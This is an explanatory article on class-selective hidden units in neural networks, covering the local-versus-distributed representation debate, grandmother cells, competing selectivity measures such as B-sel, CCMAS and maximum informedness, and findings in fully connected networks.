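# Class-selective units in neural networks: what has been found in MLPs, CNNs and RNNs

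## What is a class-selective unit, and why did it matter whether networks have them?

A class-selective unit is a computing element in a trained neural network that responds mainly to one class of input, such as photographs of buses, words containing the letter "n", or favourable product reviews. Researchers have reported selective units in networks of very different designs since the 1990s, and they still disagree about how selective the units are, how common they are, and whether the networks use them. The dispute began in psychology and neuroscience, over whether one brain cell could represent one familiar person or thing.

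### Units, layers and activations

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in successive layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the strength (the weight) of the connection that carries it, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. The older sigmoid function gives activations between 0 and 1. The rectified linear function, or ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero, so a unit's activation can be zero for much of the data.

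The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the output layer gives the answer. The layers between them are the hidden layers. Training starts from small random weights. The backpropagation algorithm compares the network's answer with the correct one, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts it slightly, repeating this over many examples. A network that classifies images usually has one output unit per class, so its output unit for "tiger shark" is class-selective by design. The reports that caused argument concern hidden units, which become selective during training although nobody specifies in advance what they should respond to.

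In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. A convolutional neural network (CNN), long the standard design for images, begins with small filters. It applies each filter across the whole image to detect one pattern in small patches. AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest and appears in many studies of selectivity, has 96 such filters in its first layer, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. Researchers generally count one filter, across all its positions, as one unit. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one word or character at a time and feeds its hidden activations back into itself, so its state at the fifth word also depends on the first four.

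### Local and distributed representation

The debate takes its vocabulary from the books that set out parallel distributed processing (PDP), a programme for modelling the mind with networks of simple units. One chapter, *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), defined a local representation as one that uses "one computing element for each entity". A network that represents twenty animals locally has twenty units, one of them for the gorilla. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

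Hinton and colleagues valued the distributed scheme because it generalizes without extra machinery. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the weights leading out of the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions too. With one unit per animal, nothing carries over unless the designer adds another mechanism, such as activation that spreads from each unit to its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues conceded that this addition blurs the contrast, because a single concept then activates many units under either scheme. The local scheme still differs in that one particular unit serves as a handle for the concept.

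Many readers drew the stronger conclusion that a single unit in a distributed network means nothing on its own. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) collects several statements of this view. Simon Thorpe wrote in 1995 that "individual units cannot be interpreted without knowing the state of other units", and Rogers and McClelland wrote in 2008 that learned internal representations "have no directly interpretable content". Martin also recounts some early evidence for it. The 1986 researchers trained a network to map the spelling of 20 words to their meanings and then removed hidden units one at a time, and each removal made the network fail on several words. But a network that small is weak evidence for a general rule. According to *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018), psychologists held the view so firmly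 that few of them examined single units to test it.

### Selectivity and sparsity

A small table shows that the stronger conclusion does not follow. Peter Földiák published it in 2009, using invented data, and Martin reproduces it. Each row is a stimulus, each column is a unit, and a dot means the unit is active for that stimulus.

| | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | u5 | u6 | u7 | u8 | u9 | u10 | Sparsity |
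|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus 1 | ● | | | | ● | | | | | | .2 |
| Stimulus 2 | | | | | | | | ● | ● | | .2 |
| Stimulus 3 | | | | ● | | | ● | | | | .2 |
| Stimulus 4 | | | | | ● | | | | | | .1 |
| Stimulus 5 | ● | | | | ● | | | | ● | ● | .4 |
| Stimulus 6 | | | ● | | | | | | ● | | .2 |
| Stimulus 7 | | ● | | | | ● | | | | | .2 |
| Stimulus 8 | | | | | | | | ● | ● | | .2 |
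| Stimulus 9 | ● | | ● | | ● | ● | | | | ● | .5 |
| Stimulus 10 | | | ● | | | | | | ● | | .2 |
| Selectivity | .3 | .1 | .3 | .1 | .4 | .2 | .1 | .2 | .5 | .2 | average .24 |

Each column shows a unit's selectivity, the share of stimuli that activate it. Unit 2 is active only for stimulus 7, a share of .1, which is the narrowest tuning possible with ten stimuli. Unit 9 is active for five stimuli, a share of .5. Each row shows the sparsity of a representation, the share of units that one stimulus activates. Stimulus 7 activates units 2 and 6, a share of .2. Lower numbers mean higher selectivity or sparsity. The average selectivity and average sparsity must be equal because both are the 24 dots divided by the 100 cells, or .24.

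The agreement holds only for the averages. Stimulus 4 has the sparsest representation in the table because it activates only unit 5, but unit 5 is also active for stimuli 1, 5 and 9. Unit 2 is perfectly selective for stimulus 7, but stimulus 7 also activates unit 6, which is active for stimulus 9 as well. Two units are active only for stimulus 3. A code that is distributed overall can therefore contain perfectly selective units, and an observer who sees that unit 2 is active knows that stimulus 7 is present without checking any other unit.

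Such a code does not strictly meet the 1986 definition, which requires every unit to help represent many entities. Martin replies that the definition describes a complete set of representations and leaves out the variety possible within that set. The table cannot show whether selective units are evidence against distributed coding. It also cannot show whether a network would use unit 2 to identify stimulus 7, because that depends on the unit's outgoing weights, which the activations do not reveal.

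Földiák's count treats every stimulus as a separate item. Most studies of trained networks deal with classes, and the same unit can look selective or unselective depending on what one counts. Martin gives the example of ten photographs of cats and ten of dogs. A unit that is active for only one cat photograph has high item selectivity. A unit that is active for all ten cats and no dogs has high class selectivity, although by Földiák's count its tuning is broad because it responds to half of the stimuli. A unit that is active for any animal on grass, cat or dog, and for none on carpet has high feature selectivity, and grass is not one of the network's output classes. Class selectivity is harder to measure in practice than in this example because real activations are graded and classes overlap.

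### Grandmother cells

Neuroscientists had argued over selective cells for two decades before the PDP books appeared. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells in the 1960s, which respond to complex stimuli and code for categories of object. At almost the same time, Jerome Lettvin proposed a cell that responds to the sight of one's grandmother. He presented the idea to his students as a story, retold by Zimmer (2009), in which a surgeon removes all the cells in a patient's brain that represent his mother. The patient still remembers the blintzes he used to eat on Thursdays but not who cooked them, and the surgeon then moves on to the cells that represent grandmothers.

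The name stuck, mostly as a term of ridicule. Both sides of the later literature cite Horace Barlow's 1972 paper, which proposed a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception. Martin cites it for the view that single neurons are the basic unit of computation in the brain. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), say the idea that one neuron could correspond to something as complicated as a grandmother has been generally rejected since Barlow's paper. These readings are compatible, because single neurons can be the right level at which to study perception even if no one neuron stands for a whole person.

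The idea revived in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from single neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One neuron responded to many different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, but it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Journalists announced the discovery of the grandmother cell. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, Quian Quiroga did not think he had found one, at least not in the original sense.

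His caution had a statistical basis. Gale and colleagues point out that the patient saw only about 100 images, and they cite an estimate that between 50 and 150 others would also have driven the neuron. Plaut and McClelland describe the estimate as the number of distinct objects to which a typical neuron in the region may respond. On the figures they report, each familiar thing activates about two neurons in every thousand, or some two million in a region of about a billion. Bowers, the main defender of grandmother cells, suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that, in the underlying analysis, .2 to 1 per cent of distinct stimuli drive a given neuron. If that share amounted to just one thing, there could be at most 500 distinct things in the world, which is far too few. The reply looks sound, though it depends on extrapolating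 from a small sample of pictures. Thorpe, in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, adds that if each concept had only one or a few neurons, experimenters who sample a tiny fraction of the brain should hardly ever find one.

### The exchange between Bowers and Plaut and McClelland

In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, gathered reports of highly selective neurons and argued that they fit theories in which each familiar word, face or object has its own unit. He also wrote that if PDP models turned out to learn local codes, this would falsify a claim that many researchers considered central to the PDP approach.

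Plaut and McClelland denied that the PDP approach had ever made the claim. They said its principle was "to discover rather than stipulate representations", and that the number of active units, or the similarity of the things that activate a given unit, would depend on the task and the learning procedure. This reply makes the PDP approach harder to refute, but it also means that only experiments can show how selective hidden units are.

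They objected to the neural evidence because no experimenter can show a neuron every possible stimulus. In a 1992 study they cited, one temporal-lobe neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face among 27 and weakly to another. The neuron may have coded for the first face, but it may equally have coded for a detail that was distinctive among the 27 but shared by thousands of other faces.

Plaut and McClelland also asked what counts as the "one thing" a unit represents. A representation is local or distributed only relative to some set of entities. In McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading, the letter units are local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, because the word "time" activates four of them, and each of the four is also activated by many other words. Outside such a model, there is no given list of entities. Plaut and McClelland mention a tulip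 in a vase on McClelland's dining table and the piece of toast that Bowers ate on a particular morning. Bowers had never seen that piece of toast before, so he cannot already have had a cell for it. If the cell is for toast in general, it ignores differences between kinds of toast that sometimes matter, and the same problem arises for any other category the theorist chooses.

Bowers replied in 2010 and repeated the reply in a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. The post insists that the theory concerns only familiar categories. McClelland needs a cell for a particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell will do, and he recognises a tulip when the cell's firing passes some threshold. Bowers treats his critics' argument as a complaint that the brain has too few neurons. His reply answers that complaint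 well, but it is less satisfying on where one category ends and the next begins. Even his allies did not agree on the terms. In a comment under the post, Max Coltheart objected that a grandmother is an individual, so a cell that responds to a category, however narrow, is by definition not a grandmother cell. By his standard, a hidden unit that responds to all buses would not qualify either, however cleanly it separated them from everything else.

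### Why artificial networks allow a cleaner test

Several of these difficulties are smaller in artificial networks. An experimenter can record every hidden unit, so the hit rate no longer depends on where an electrode lands. In a network trained on labelled data, the designer has also fixed the list of classes. This removes much of the difficulty of deciding which categories to test, at least when asking whether a unit is selective for one of those classes. The experimenter can also present every input in the dataset. Gale and colleagues chose a simple pattern-classification task, with a standard set of 500 patterns in ten classes, partly so that they could test each network on every pattern.

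Even networks that work on photographs can be tested on far more images than a patient can. The patient of 2005 saw about a hundred pictures. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and recorded how hidden units responded to the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Because computing time was limited, they analysed only around 90 per cent of the filters in the last convolutional layer and roughly 60 per cent of the units in the two fully connected hidden layers.

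The sampling objection still partly applies to networks. A unit that had responded only to buses could also respond to a photograph of something else from outside the dataset, and nobody can test every possible photograph on a network any more than on a brain. Gale and colleagues count a unit as selective if it is selective over all the data one could reasonably expect the network to tell apart, and they leave experimenters and reviewers to decide what is reasonable.

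## How is the selectivity of a unit measured?

Running a dataset through a network gives each hidden unit a list of activations, one for each input. In a class-selective unit, the activations for one class differ clearly from the rest, but this difference can be defined in several ways. Researchers have assessed selectivity with a plot, half a dozen formulas and artificially generated images, and the same unit can look perfectly selective by one method and barely selective by another.

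The first method was a plot, which Berkeley and colleagues introduced in 1995 for networks that solved logic problems. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, adapted it for networks that recall lists of words. Each input is a point whose horizontal position shows the unit's activation. The vertical position is arbitrary and keeps points from hiding one another, which is why the plot was later called a jitterplot. In one plot from the 2015 paper, the unit's activation is near 1 for every word containing the letter "k" and near 0 for every other word. A jitterplot shows all the activations, but it gives no number to compare across networks, and inspecting thousands of plots is impractical. Martin measured 9,547 units and printed plots of nine.

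### Gaps between classes

Bowers and his collaborators turned the visible gap in such a plot into a score, now known as Bowers selectivity or B-sel. For a class A:

B-sel = (lowest activation in class A) − (highest activation outside class A)

If the result is negative because the classes overlap, Martin sets the score to zero. The unit's overall score is then its highest score for any class. The "k" unit scored .73, so the word with "k" that activated it least still activated it .73 more than the most activating word without "k".

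B-sel suits Bowers's purpose of finding units that behave like the dedicated units of a localist model, but it is too strict as a general measure. It depends on only two inputs, so one outlying image can reduce it to zero however well the unit separates the others. It also depends on the scale of the activations. ReLU activations, unlike sigmoid ones, have no upper limit, so a gap of .5 means little without rescaling.

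Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, proposed a graded measure called top-class selectivity, which they renamed recall at perfect precision in 2020. It is the proportion of a class's members that activate a unit more than any non-member does. If 30 of 100 bus photographs activate the unit more than any photograph of something else, the score is .30. A score of 1 means the class is completely separated from everything else, which is also the condition for a B-sel above zero.

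A single intruder, meaning an image from another class, can still make the score very low if it activates the unit strongly. AlexNet's output unit for goldfinches scored only 8.4 per cent before the network's final normalising step, although almost all goldfinch photographs activated it more than most other photographs did. The 2020 paper therefore adds a looser version of the score that tolerates 5 per cent of intruders.

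### Differences between averages

Class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS, came from neuroscience. Ari Morcos and colleagues brought it into the study of trained networks in 2018. It compares the mean activation for class A with the mean for everything else:

CCMAS = (mean of A − mean of the rest) / (mean of A + mean of the rest)

The score is easier to read as a ratio. If the mean for A is r times the mean for the rest, the CCMAS is s = (r − 1)/(r + 1), so r = (1 + s)/(1 − s). A CCMAS of .33 means a ratio of about 2 to 1, .5 means 3 to 1, .8 means 9 to 1 (Martin gives 10 to 1, which is slightly too high), and .98 means 99 to 1. Near the top of the scale, a small difference in score therefore reflects a large difference in ratio.

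*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) first averages a convolutional filter's activation over all positions in the image. A filter that responds strongly to a small object in one corner will therefore have a low average activation for that image. Leavitt and Morcos chose CCMAS partly because it is differentiable, meaning that the score changes smoothly as the weights change. They could therefore include it in training to raise or lower selectivity. B-sel and precision are harder to use this way.

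CCMAS uses only two averages, so it doesn't measure how activations are spread around them. A high class mean may come from moderate responses to every member or from strong responses to a few. The score can also be nearly as high for a second class as for the first. Gale and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet that scored .813 for maypoles and .808 for chainsaws, although the images that activated it most strongly were most often of orangutans. The formula also requires non-negative activations. If the mean for the other classes is below zero, CCMAS can exceed its supposed maximum of 1.

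### The strongest inputs

Several methods use only the inputs that activate a unit most. Bolei Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit and asked people what the critical patches showed. If 50 of the 60 showed lamps, the unit had a precision of 50/60, or .83. In 2015 they described any unit above .75 as an object detector. Gale and colleagues approximated the procedure without human raters by counting how many of the 60 images belong to the same output class, which measures class selectivity rather than feature selectivity.

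Precision is calculated only from the images above the cut-off. An ImageNet class has more than a thousand photographs, so a unit could reach a precision of 1.0 by responding to 60 of them and not to the other 95 per cent. The cut-off also varies between studies, which have used 60, 100 and 1,000 images. In a dataset with only 50 examples per class, even a perfect unit could reach a precision of only .83 with a cut-off of 60. Martin avoids this by setting the cut-off at the size of the class, or at the number of active inputs if that is smaller.

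Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, applies to convolutional filters and uses their responses at each position in an image. It relies on about 60,000 images with maps that mark, pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears. The concepts range from colours and textures to parts and whole objects. The method compares the region in which a filter is strongly active with the region that a concept occupies:

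Intersection over union = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

A filter counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds .04, which is a low threshold. If the filter's region and the concept's region cover 100 pixels each and share only eight, the score is 8/192, or just over .04. The method also cannot find a concept that is missing from its list. Martin cites Chris Olah and colleagues, who found units that respond where a high-contrast patch of an image adjoins a low-contrast one, a feature they had not thought to look for.

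Activation maximization generates an image to make a unit's activation as large as possible, instead of choosing one from a list. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues described the approach in 2009. Adjusting the pixels directly tends to produce noise that people cannot interpret, so Gale and colleagues used a later version that adjusts the inputs to a second network, which generates realistic pictures. They made 100 pictures for each unit and asked volunteers whether the pictures had an object in common. If the pictures all look like lighthouses, that suggests the unit prefers lighthouses, but it does not show how many real photographs of lighthouses, or of other things, would activate the unit.

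### Hits and false alarms

Maximum informedness accounts for both misses and false alarms. An activation above a chosen threshold counts as a prediction of class A. The hit rate (also called sensitivity or recall) is the share of class A inputs with activations above the threshold. The correct-rejection rate, or specificity, is the share of all other inputs with activations at or below it.

Informedness = hit rate + correct-rejection rate − 1

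The experimenter tries every threshold for every class and keeps the highest score. The score is 0 for a threshold that does no better than guessing and 1 for a threshold that completely separates the class from the others. The statistic was used earlier in medicine, as Youden's J, and later in the work of David Powers. Martin proposed it for hidden units and judged it more reliable than the other three measures he compared, B-sel, CCMAS and precision.

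Informedness has two limitations. First, the score is 1 whenever a class is completely separated, however small the gap, so B-sel is better for comparing the very best units. Second, and more important in large datasets, a unit can score highly even when most of the images above the threshold belong to other classes. Suppose there are 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, and a unit has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a correct-rejection rate of 99 per cent. Its informedness is .89, but it produces 900 hits and 9,990 false alarms (1 per cent of the 999,000 other images), so more than nine in ten of the images above the threshold belong to other classes.

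Gale and colleagues use "false-alarm rate" for two different quantities. They define it as the share of non-members above the threshold, which cannot exceed .09 for a unit with an informedness of .91. When they report a rate of over 99 per cent for such a unit in AlexNet, they mean the share of above-threshold images that are non-members. Both quantities are useful, but a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge the unit.

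### One invented unit, five scores

The same unit can score very differently on different measures. The table shows this for three invented units, using 10 classes of 100 images each. The first unit has an activation of 1 for 10 images of class A and 0 for every other image. The second has an activation of 1 for all of class A and 0 for everything else. The third has an activation of .9 for all of class A and .8 for everything else. All three resemble examples that Gale and colleagues constructed to expose the faults of CCMAS. Precision is calculated using Martin's rule for the cut-off.

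| Measure | Active for 10 images of A only | Active for all of A only | .9 for A, .8 for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCMAS | 1.0 | 1.0 | .06 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recall at perfect precision | .10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum informedness | .10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B-sel | 0 | 1.0 | .10 |

For the first unit, the mean of class A is .1 and the mean of the rest is 0, so CCMAS is .1 divided by .1, or 1.0. The score would be the same if only one image of A activated the unit, because it reaches its maximum whenever only one class activates the unit.

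Precision is 1.0 because only the ten active images are counted, and all ten belong to A. With Zhou's 60 images, the experimenter would have to add 50 of the 990 images tied at zero activation. About one in eleven of those 990 belongs to A, so precision would fall to roughly .24.

Recall at perfect precision is .10 because ten of the hundred members of A have higher activations than every non-member. The other ninety have an activation of 0, as do all the non-members. Maximum informedness is also .10, because the best threshold, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1, gives a hit rate of .10 and a correct-rejection rate of 1.0, and the measure is their sum minus 1. B-sel is 0 because the least active member of A and the most active non-member both have an activation of 0.

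The scores differ because they measure different properties of the unit. It is active only for images of class A, so CCMAS and precision are high, but it is silent for nine out of ten of those images, which lowers the other scores. It would be odd to call such a unit a detector of class A. A more natural guess is that it responds to some feature that a few members of the class share.

CCMAS errs in the opposite direction for the third unit, which separates class A perfectly but scores only .06 because the ratio of the two means is close to 1. A researcher who ranked units by CCMAS would put this unit near the bottom and the first unit at the top.

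### Off-selectivity and bands of activation

The selective units described so far are selectively on, meaning that they are more active for their class than for others. A unit can also be selectively off, meaning that it is less active for one class than for all the rest. Bowers's original formula allowed for both with a scale from −1 to +1, where a unit at −1 is silent for every member of a class and fully active for everything else. In one network, Bowers and colleagues found that four of the 33 selective units were off units. They suggested that these four were "anything-but" units, which help to represent every letter except one, and concluded that it was probably best not to call them localist.

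Most studies report only on-selectivity. Testing for off-selectivity as well makes little difference to the average score on most measures, according to Martin, but CCMAS becomes misleading. The invented unit above does not respond to any image in classes B to J. Each of those nine classes therefore has a mean of zero and a CCMAS of −1, so the unit counts as perfectly off-selective for all nine. By maximum informedness, adapted to look for low activations, its off-selectivity score for class B is only about .01, because 10 of the 900 images outside B activate it.

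Taking the highest score, on or off, still reduces the unit to one class against the rest, which can hide other patterns in its activations. Berkeley and colleagues found a unit whose activations fell into four separate bands. All the problems in the top band involved OR, those in the next NOT BOTH...AND, and those in the third IF...THEN, while the problems in the lowest band had no feature in common. Calling it an OR unit would be correct but would leave out two of its three interpretable bands. Martin reproduces a less clear-cut example from Bowers's work, a unit that is highly selective for "l". Words beginning with "d" activate it between .35 and .5, and words beginning with "b" stay below .15.

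If a unit had activations of 0, .33, .67 and 1 for four equally large classes, its activation would identify the class every time. Its B-sel would be .33 and its CCMAS .5, and you couldn't tell from either number that it distinguishes all four. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that a unit that carries some information about many classes will have a low score on their index.

### Why counts of detectors do not compare

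Many papers report how many "detectors" or "localist units" a network contains. This count depends on the selectivity measure and the threshold, and both have changed even within the same research groups.

In 2014, Bowers's group called a unit localist if its B-sel exceeded .5. In their 2015 paper (published in the journal's 2016 volume), Bowers and colleagues labelled units above .1, which gave 33 selective units in a network that had 14 at a threshold of .5. Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, set the main criterion at .5, although Martin later gives it as .3 in one passage and .1 in another. Vankov and Bowers also checked .4 and .3 where they had found nothing, and labelled units above .3 in one figure. They applied .1 only to untrained networks, to rule out selective units that existed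 before learning.

In 2015, Zhou's group defined a detector as a unit with a precision above .75, but in 2017 the group switched to an intersection over union above .04. These criteria can give completely different results. Gale and colleagues examined the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for buses in one network and found no buses among the 60 ImageNet images that activated it most strongly.

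Different criteria can give very different counts of selective units in the same networks. In Martin's networks for classifying irises, 97 per cent of units exceeded Zhou's precision threshold, while 2 per cent exceeded Bowers's B-sel of .5. He knew of no theoretical reason for either value, and his scores did not split naturally into two groups at either threshold. A difference between two published counts may therefore be due entirely to the criteria. Counts made with the same measure and threshold can still show whether, for example, longer training produces more selective units.

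### Average precision and entropy

Some scores don't need an activation cut-off. Average precision ranks all inputs from highest to lowest activation, calculates the precision at the position of each class member, and averages the results. If a class has three members and they come first, second and fourth, the precisions are 1, 1 and .75, and the average is .92. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) used average precision on the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire to find units in language models that respond to one of five personality traits, following a 2020 method by Xavier Suau and colleagues.

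Average precision fixes the most serious fault of ordinary precision, because class members that fail to activate the unit lower the score. Suppose one treats all the images that do not activate the invented unit as tied. Its ten active images then have a precision of 1 and the other ninety class members have a precision of .1, so the unit scores .19. Harada and Hamada largely avoid such ties by using each unit's summed input before the activation function. Average precision also responds better than informedness to false alarms when a class is rare. In preliminary tests, Martin found that the two measures behaved much alike, but his datasets had only three or ten classes, too few for the difference to matter much.

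The score has other faults. It depends only on rank, so a tiny gap in activation counts as much as a large one, and it still compares one class with all the others. A unit whose activation is unrelated to the class scores about the share of inputs in that class, which is .1 with ten equal classes and .2 with five, so raw scores from different datasets can't be compared directly.

Entropy measures how evenly a quantity is spread. For a unit, one can convert the mean activation for each class into a share p, so that the shares add up to 1, and compute −Σ p log₂ p. A unit that responds to only one class scores 0, and one that responds equally to four classes scores 2. The measure covers all the classes, but it has the same main fault as CCMAS. The invented unit gets the most selective score possible, 0, because class A accounts for all of its activation, even though ninety members of the class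 produce none. The four-band unit scores 1.46 out of a possible 2, so it looks unselective although its activation identifies every class.

Even with a better score, researchers still have to decide which units to call selective. Harada and Hamada set no minimum score. They took the 1,000 highest-ranked units for each trait in one analysis and the top 10 per cent in another. Any network with enough units would yield 1,000 "selective" ones by the first rule, even if it had never been trained. With only 60 statements and many thousands of units to search, some units would also score well by chance.

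## What selective units have been found in fully connected networks?

In a 1986 experiment by Hinton and colleagues, removing any one hidden unit made a 20-word network fail on several words. This is evidence against a dedicated unit for each word, but it is little evidence about units for anything broader. If the words that failed together shared a letter or an element of meaning, removing a unit perfectly selective for that letter or element would have had the same effect. Testing this required recording what activated each unit.

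### Logic problems and mushrooms

In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995), Berkeley and his collaborators examined the hidden unit activations of a network that judged short arguments such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". According to Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, the network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units, and it learned to report the type and validity of 576 arguments. The hidden units were "value units", whose activation follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, so they respond strongly only when their summed input lies in a narrow range.

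The researchers made a jitterplot of each hidden unit's activations for all 576 arguments and looked for bands. They then checked what the arguments in each band had in common. A shared property could be either an input bit with the same value throughout the band or a pair of bits that were always equal or always opposite within the band.

Hidden unit 8 gave the clearest result. Its mean activation was .03 for the 192 arguments with OR, .11 for the 192 with IF...THEN and .82 for the 192 with NOT BOTH...AND. Those means give a CCMAS of .84 for NOT BOTH...AND. Berkeley calls the unit a connective detector. Detecting the connective is fairly easy here, because two of the fourteen inputs encode it directly, as 01, 11 or 10. A unit that responds to those two inputs and mostly ignores the other twelve will have three levels of activation.

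Berkeley also says that unit 8 was not typical. In unit 3, 456 of the 576 arguments fell into a band near zero and had no property in common. The unit's other bands depended on more complicated properties, such as how the first variable in the first premise related to the variable in the conclusion. The arguments in most of the network's bands did share some property, but this is more easily true of small bands than large ones, and a band containing a single argument would have 14 constant bits.

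The network represented whole arguments less locally. All valid modus ponens arguments (the "If A then B" form above) fell into a single band in each of the ten hidden units, and the properties associated with those bands came close to the textbook rule. The rule was therefore represented by a pattern across the ten units, although at least one of them was easy to interpret alone. Berkeley took these results as a prima facie case that such networks are symbolic systems, but *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* calls that conclusion premature.

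Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, applied the method to a network with four hidden value units that had learned to sort 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms into edible and inedible. Unit 1 responded to mushrooms with a foul odour, which marks them as poisonous. All the mushrooms in unit 3's two active bands were inedible, so the unit has perfect precision for the inedible class within those bands. Dawson and Medler do not give its hit rate. Unit 2 was harder to describe because one of its bands contained both poisonous and edible mushrooms.

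The network classified every mushroom correctly, although none of its units was active for edible mushrooms in general. Of the 4,208 edible examples, 4,064 (97 per cent) fell into the lowest band of all four units, and the network classified them as edible because no unit had signalled poison. It needed units 0 and 2 in combination to classify the other 144.

The unusual activation function may have helped to produce the bands. Dawson and Medler note that the 1995 study did not find them typical of networks with the ordinary sigmoid function. According to Martin, however, Berkeley and Gunay found similar bands in a sigmoid network in 2004. They claimed that the bands emerge only in the smallest network that can solve the task, which would mean that the bands result from limited capacity.

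### Random pairings

Vankov and Bowers found that a three-layer network developed distributed codes when it learned to map random binary patterns to other random binary patterns. The task had seemed likely to need selective units because, when inputs and outputs are paired arbitrarily, similar inputs do not have similar outputs. A distributed code automatically generalizes across similar inputs, which causes errors in such a task. A dedicated unit for each item would avoid these errors. Martin puts the total at 40 models, none of which had a local code.

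He also objects that the criterion was too coarse. Vankov and Bowers disregarded every unit with lower selectivity, so they could not tell whether arbitrary pairings had raised or lowered selectivity in general. But his summary leaves out an exception, since local codes did appear in a three-layer network trained on face images, where inputs took graded values and several images shared an output. A unit there could respond to a group of related inputs, which random one-to-one pairs do not provide.

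### Classes built around a shared block

Gale and colleagues constructed such groups deliberately. Their standard dataset had ten classes of 50 inputs each, and each input was a string of 500 bits. Each class had its own block of 50 positions, all set to 1 in every member of the class. The other 450 positions held random bits, a third of them 1s. A network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units learned to produce a particular 50-bit output for each class.

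A class-selective unit for this task is easy to design by hand. It has equal positive weights from the 50 positions in one block and zero weights from all other positions. A member of that class then gives a sum of 50, while other inputs give about 17 on average and hardly ever more than 30, so a threshold of 40 separates them. Ten such units would be enough to solve the task, so the experiment tests whether training produces them when it doesn't have to.

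Gale and colleagues counted a unit as a local code if the gap between one class and all the others exceeded .05, and they included off units in the count. Every network reached 100 per cent accuracy, and local codes usually made up between 0 and 10 per cent of the hidden layer. The number of local codes was highest in networks with about 1,000 hidden units, while the percentage was highest in networks with about 500. Networks of both sizes had roughly 20 local codes each, or two per class.

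Gale and colleagues put the probability that a unit would separate all 50 members of a class from the rest by chance at less than one in 10⁶⁹. That calculation assumes a random ordering of the 500 activations, but members of a class share 50 input bits, so even an untrained unit would tend to give them somewhat similar activations. Counting local codes in untrained networks would have been a better control, though this seems unlikely to have removed the effect.

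The peak at 500 hidden units is hard to reconcile with Berkeley and Gunay's claim about minimal networks, because this task requires far fewer units. Gale and colleagues suggest that larger networks have so much spare capacity that they no longer need local codes, but they do not explain why the need should disappear only above 500 units, when a network of that size already has plenty of spare capacity.

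The shared block had a clearer influence. Local codes became much more common when the random bits contained fewer 1s, which made the block stand out. They became rarer when the researchers switched some of the block's bits to 0 at random, and disappeared when about 40 per cent had been switched. The block was then still nearly twice as dense in 1s as its surroundings, so the classes remained distinct. Gale and colleagues conclude that there was no longer any pressure to learn local codes. However, many units may still have preferred one class without qualifying as local codes, because a single atypical input can close the required gap between that class and the rest.

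They write that the number of selective units stopped changing once a network reached full accuracy, but also that more local codes emerged with longer training. Both can be true if small gaps already existed and kept widening until they passed .05.

Gale and colleagues had chosen 50-bit outputs, with half the bits on, because they worried that one-hot outputs, in which a single output unit stands for each class, would induce local codes in the hidden layer. When they tried one-hot outputs, however, very few local codes emerged. They infer that a network benefits from a small number of local codes and adds few of its own if the output layer already supplies them. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the switch also reduced the output layer from 50 units to ten and the number of active output units from 25 to one.

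### Dropout

Dropout turns off a random share of hidden units at each training step, usually to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Gale and colleagues trained between 220 and 310 networks at each of five dropout rates and counted the local codes in each one.

| Dropout rate | Networks | Mean local codes | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.44 | 4.55 | 8–34 |
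| 20% | 310 | 16.13 | 4.19 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.65 | 4.96 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.54 | 8.05 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.80 | 24.53 | 0–125 |

They describe the result as a general increase, but the mean first falls from 18.44 to 16.13. This drop is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to sampling error.

Their explanation is that local codes protect a network against missing units. At a dropout rate of 20 per cent, they reason, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information at every step, while a local code loses all of its information in one step out of five, on average, and none in the rest. Duplicate units for the same class would make a total loss rarer.

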